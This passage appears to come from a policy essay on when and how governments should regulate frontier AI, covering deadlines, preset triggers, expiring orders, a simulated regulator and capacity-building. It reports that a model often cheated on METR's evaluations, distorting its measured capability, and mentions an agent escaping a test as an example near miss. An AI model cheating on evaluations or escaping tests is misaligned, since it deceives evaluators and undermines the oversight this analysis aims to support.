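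Ball also doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He would have the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that opt in, and would protect those developers from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Competition among these bodies might show which approach works best. But the bodies might also compete by being lenient, so Ball proposes safeguards against that.

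Most of these objections are to detailed rules that last for years, and they count for much less against a demand for documents or an order that stops one release for two weeks. The exception is the objection that officials know too little, since officials who don't understand a model can make a bad two-week order as easily as a bad law. But the order does less damage before somebody corrects it.

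### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better knowledge can make a problem harder to fix. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it needs. By the time its effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the real problems, they had already built towns around cars.

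A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user overnight, so a regulator that acts late can still fix a good deal. Problems are much harder to fix after a model has been released for anyone to download, or after thousands of businesses have replaced staff and software with an AI system. A regulator should therefore be more willing to act before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it updates a model it controls.

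Rapid change can leave regulators with no good time to act. Suppose officials need twelve months to understand a new kind of AI agent, but businesses come to depend on it within nine. By the time officials know enough to act, they can no longer do so without much disruption. They could learn faster by examining the agent before its release, or ask the developer to release it in stages so that businesses take longer to depend on it. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. Deadlines, preset triggers and expiring orders are attempts to follow that advice without waiting indefinitely.

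### Deadlines that companies cannot outwait

A deadline limits how much a company can gain by stalling. The test gives a rough upper limit for the deadline, because the gentle step is worth trying only if t1 is less than [q(c2 + h·t2) − c1]/h. With the firm step from the example and an even chance that talks succeed, the limit is 19 months when the harm is 0.5 a month, but only 2.8 months when the harm is 5 a month. A single statutory deadline for every kind of dispute would be too short for some and much too long for others.

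As AI development speeds up, systems also change more before a fixed deadline arrives. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of eight frontier labs on 20 benchmarks and found that a typical lab improved its best score about every 2.5 to 3.3 months, depending on the ability tested. At that rate, a lab would improve its best score about twice before a six-month deadline. Officials could instead set the deadline at six months or the developer's next major release, whichever came first. A developer might then label a major release as minor, so the deadline should depend on a measured change in ability or the start of a large training run.

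Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish two numbers: how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Time-horizon tests of one model take METR at least one to two weeks, which fits easily between improvements. But METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, roughly as long as a typical lab needs to improve its score. If thorough checks take longer than building, evaluators will always be reporting on the previous system. A regulator could treat that as a reason to require more evaluators, faster access for them or a slower release.

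### Triggers and who reads them

A preset trigger lets people agree on a response before anyone knows whom it will hurt. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. This works well because everyone sees the same price and the halt is usually short. AI has no equally clear measure, and attempts to find one show how hard it would be to write a trigger into law.

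When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Whether a law requiring a review at 100 hours applied would have depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which would have made the model look weaker, though a model that cheats on its tests is arguably more worrying. METR's tests also become unreliable above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

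OpenAI has proposed limiting the pace of development using a common measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the proposal but notes that scores are hard to compare because developers divide text into pieces differently, and that the measure covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same on OpenAI's own chart because nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training. A trigger based on perplexity would have missed that progress, just as the thresholds that Ball criticises missed reasoning models.

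A trigger also needs someone other than the developer to decide when it has been met. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which applies when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the policy and METR's report on Anthropic that the company had probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence. Informed people still disagree about whether Anthropic has passed the threshold, even though it was written down in advance and includes a number.

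False alarms are another reason to be careful about what a trigger sets off. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and a trigger catches 90% of dangerous models but also goes off for 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real. An automatic ban would therefore mostly affect safe models. An automatic two-week examination would be much easier to justify, and officials could reserve stronger measures for models that did badly in it. They could also use several different triggers and let any one start an examination, since each is likely to miss something. If a developer withheld the data needed to tell whether a trigger had gone off, officials could assume that it had.

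### Orders that expire

An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken order. If an order costs a developer and its customers 10 units a month, a wrong order that lasts two weeks costs about 5, while one that lasts until a court overturns it after two years costs 240. Officials who want to extend an order must also justify it again, using what they have learned since. The June controls on Anthropic's models ended only because officials chose to lift them.

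The length of an order should depend on how long it takes to learn something useful. METR needs at least one to two weeks for its standard tests, so a five-day order would normally expire before anyone had results to show a judge. Two weeks with one extension would be better for a single suspected flaw. An order about a developer's whole research process might need three months, and officials should need stronger evidence to impose it.

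Expiring orders have two weaknesses. Officials may renew them out of habit, which turns a temporary measure into a permanent one that no legislature approved. Limiting the number of renewals, or letting only courts grant them, would make this harder. A company may also refuse to cooperate and wait for the order to end. The order's term could exclude any days when the company withholds information that officials have lawfully demanded.

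Detailed rules can expire too. If a legislature sets a threshold for dangerous models, it could make the number expire after two years but let the regulator keep the power to set a new one. If the whole law were set to expire, companies could lobby to delay its renewal until it did, and the regulator would lose its staff just as they became experienced.

### The simulated regulator

Dave and colleagues built a simulation of AI developers, evaluators, customers, funders, news media and a regulator. The regulator combines several of these designs. Each round represents a month. The regulator responds to public information, such as incident reports and news coverage, and cannot see how capable or safe the models really are. Its response becomes stronger when the incident rate passes 5%, 15% and 25%.

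The steps have different waiting periods, which apply when the regulator follows fixed rules. (When a language model plays the regulator, there is only a three-month gap after any intervention.)

| Step | Waiting period |
| --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitment | 3 months |
| Public advisory | 4 months |
| Required safety disclosure | 6 months |
| Audit | 8 months |
| Sanction | 10 months |
| Emergency investigation | None |

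The regulator can also issue guidance before liability for harm from open models is settled. The emergency investigation overrides all the waiting periods when a critical incident occurs.

The simulation is not evidence that this arrangement works. Dave and colleagues used it to study whether evaluators should keep benchmark questions private, and they call it a way of generating hypotheses. Most of its settings, including the design of the regulator, are their own modelling choices. The arrangement still has two useful features. The waiting periods leave time to see whether a step has had any effect. In the simulation, developers change their spending gradually over three months, so a regulator that judged a pledge after one month would see little of the result. The emergency step lets the regulator act before a waiting period ends if something terrible happens.

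A real agency should change at least two things. If it copied these numbers and waited out each period before taking the next step, it would need 21 months to move from a voluntary commitment to a sanction, almost as long as the 24-month climb. It should be able to end a waiting period early when a company has clearly refused to cooperate. The emergency step is also available only after a critical incident, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm. A near miss, such as an agent that escapes from a test but does no damage, should be enough to trigger it.

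### Building capacity before using it

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" is the most ambitious attempt to satisfy both sides. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well. Governments would hire experts, set up secure testing, gain access to information about frontier models, and pass laws that give agencies flexible powers to use if the need becomes clear. Winter and Bullock argue that AI could transform society within ten years, that how it would do so is very uncertain, and that a competent agency takes years to build. If so, a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late.

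In the test, this kind of preparation makes firm steps faster and less likely to be mistaken. Suppose it cuts the cost of a firm step from 20 to 10 and its length from two months to two weeks. At a harm of 5 a month, the total cost of acting firmly now falls from 30 to 12.5. The break-even harm for a six-month gentle step also falls, from 1.8 a month to about 0.7, so a well-prepared regulator has reason to act firmly in more cases. This may surprise supporters who see radical optionality mainly as restraint. The effect is smaller if companies take a capable regulator's requests more seriously. If that raises a gentle step's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, the break-even harm falls only to 1.25 a month.

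Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of money and political capital on preparation, even with a 95% chance of wasting it. That is too much as a general principle, since governments have other disasters to prepare for, but the sums are currently so small that the principle hardly matters. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The US government's AI testing center has a budget of $15 million a year, which would pay for that much use by about 25 researchers. The $84 million that one think tank says the center needs would pay for 140.

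A more serious objection is that officials can misuse powers they hold in reserve, as some critics of the June order against Anthropic suspected. Expiry dates, written reasons and quick access to a court would reduce this danger without making the agency much slower. Legislators should add these safeguards when they create the powers, because a government will have little interest in limiting itself during an emergency.

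Radical optionality also doesn't tell officials when to stop preparing and act. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if dire risks appear, but they don't say what evidence would show this. A government that adopted their approach would still need triggers for action and someone independent to judge whether they had been met. The new capacity would also take time to build. If serious danger is only months away, officials will have to face it with their existing powers and with outside evaluators whose access to frontier models still depends largely on the companies' own policies.
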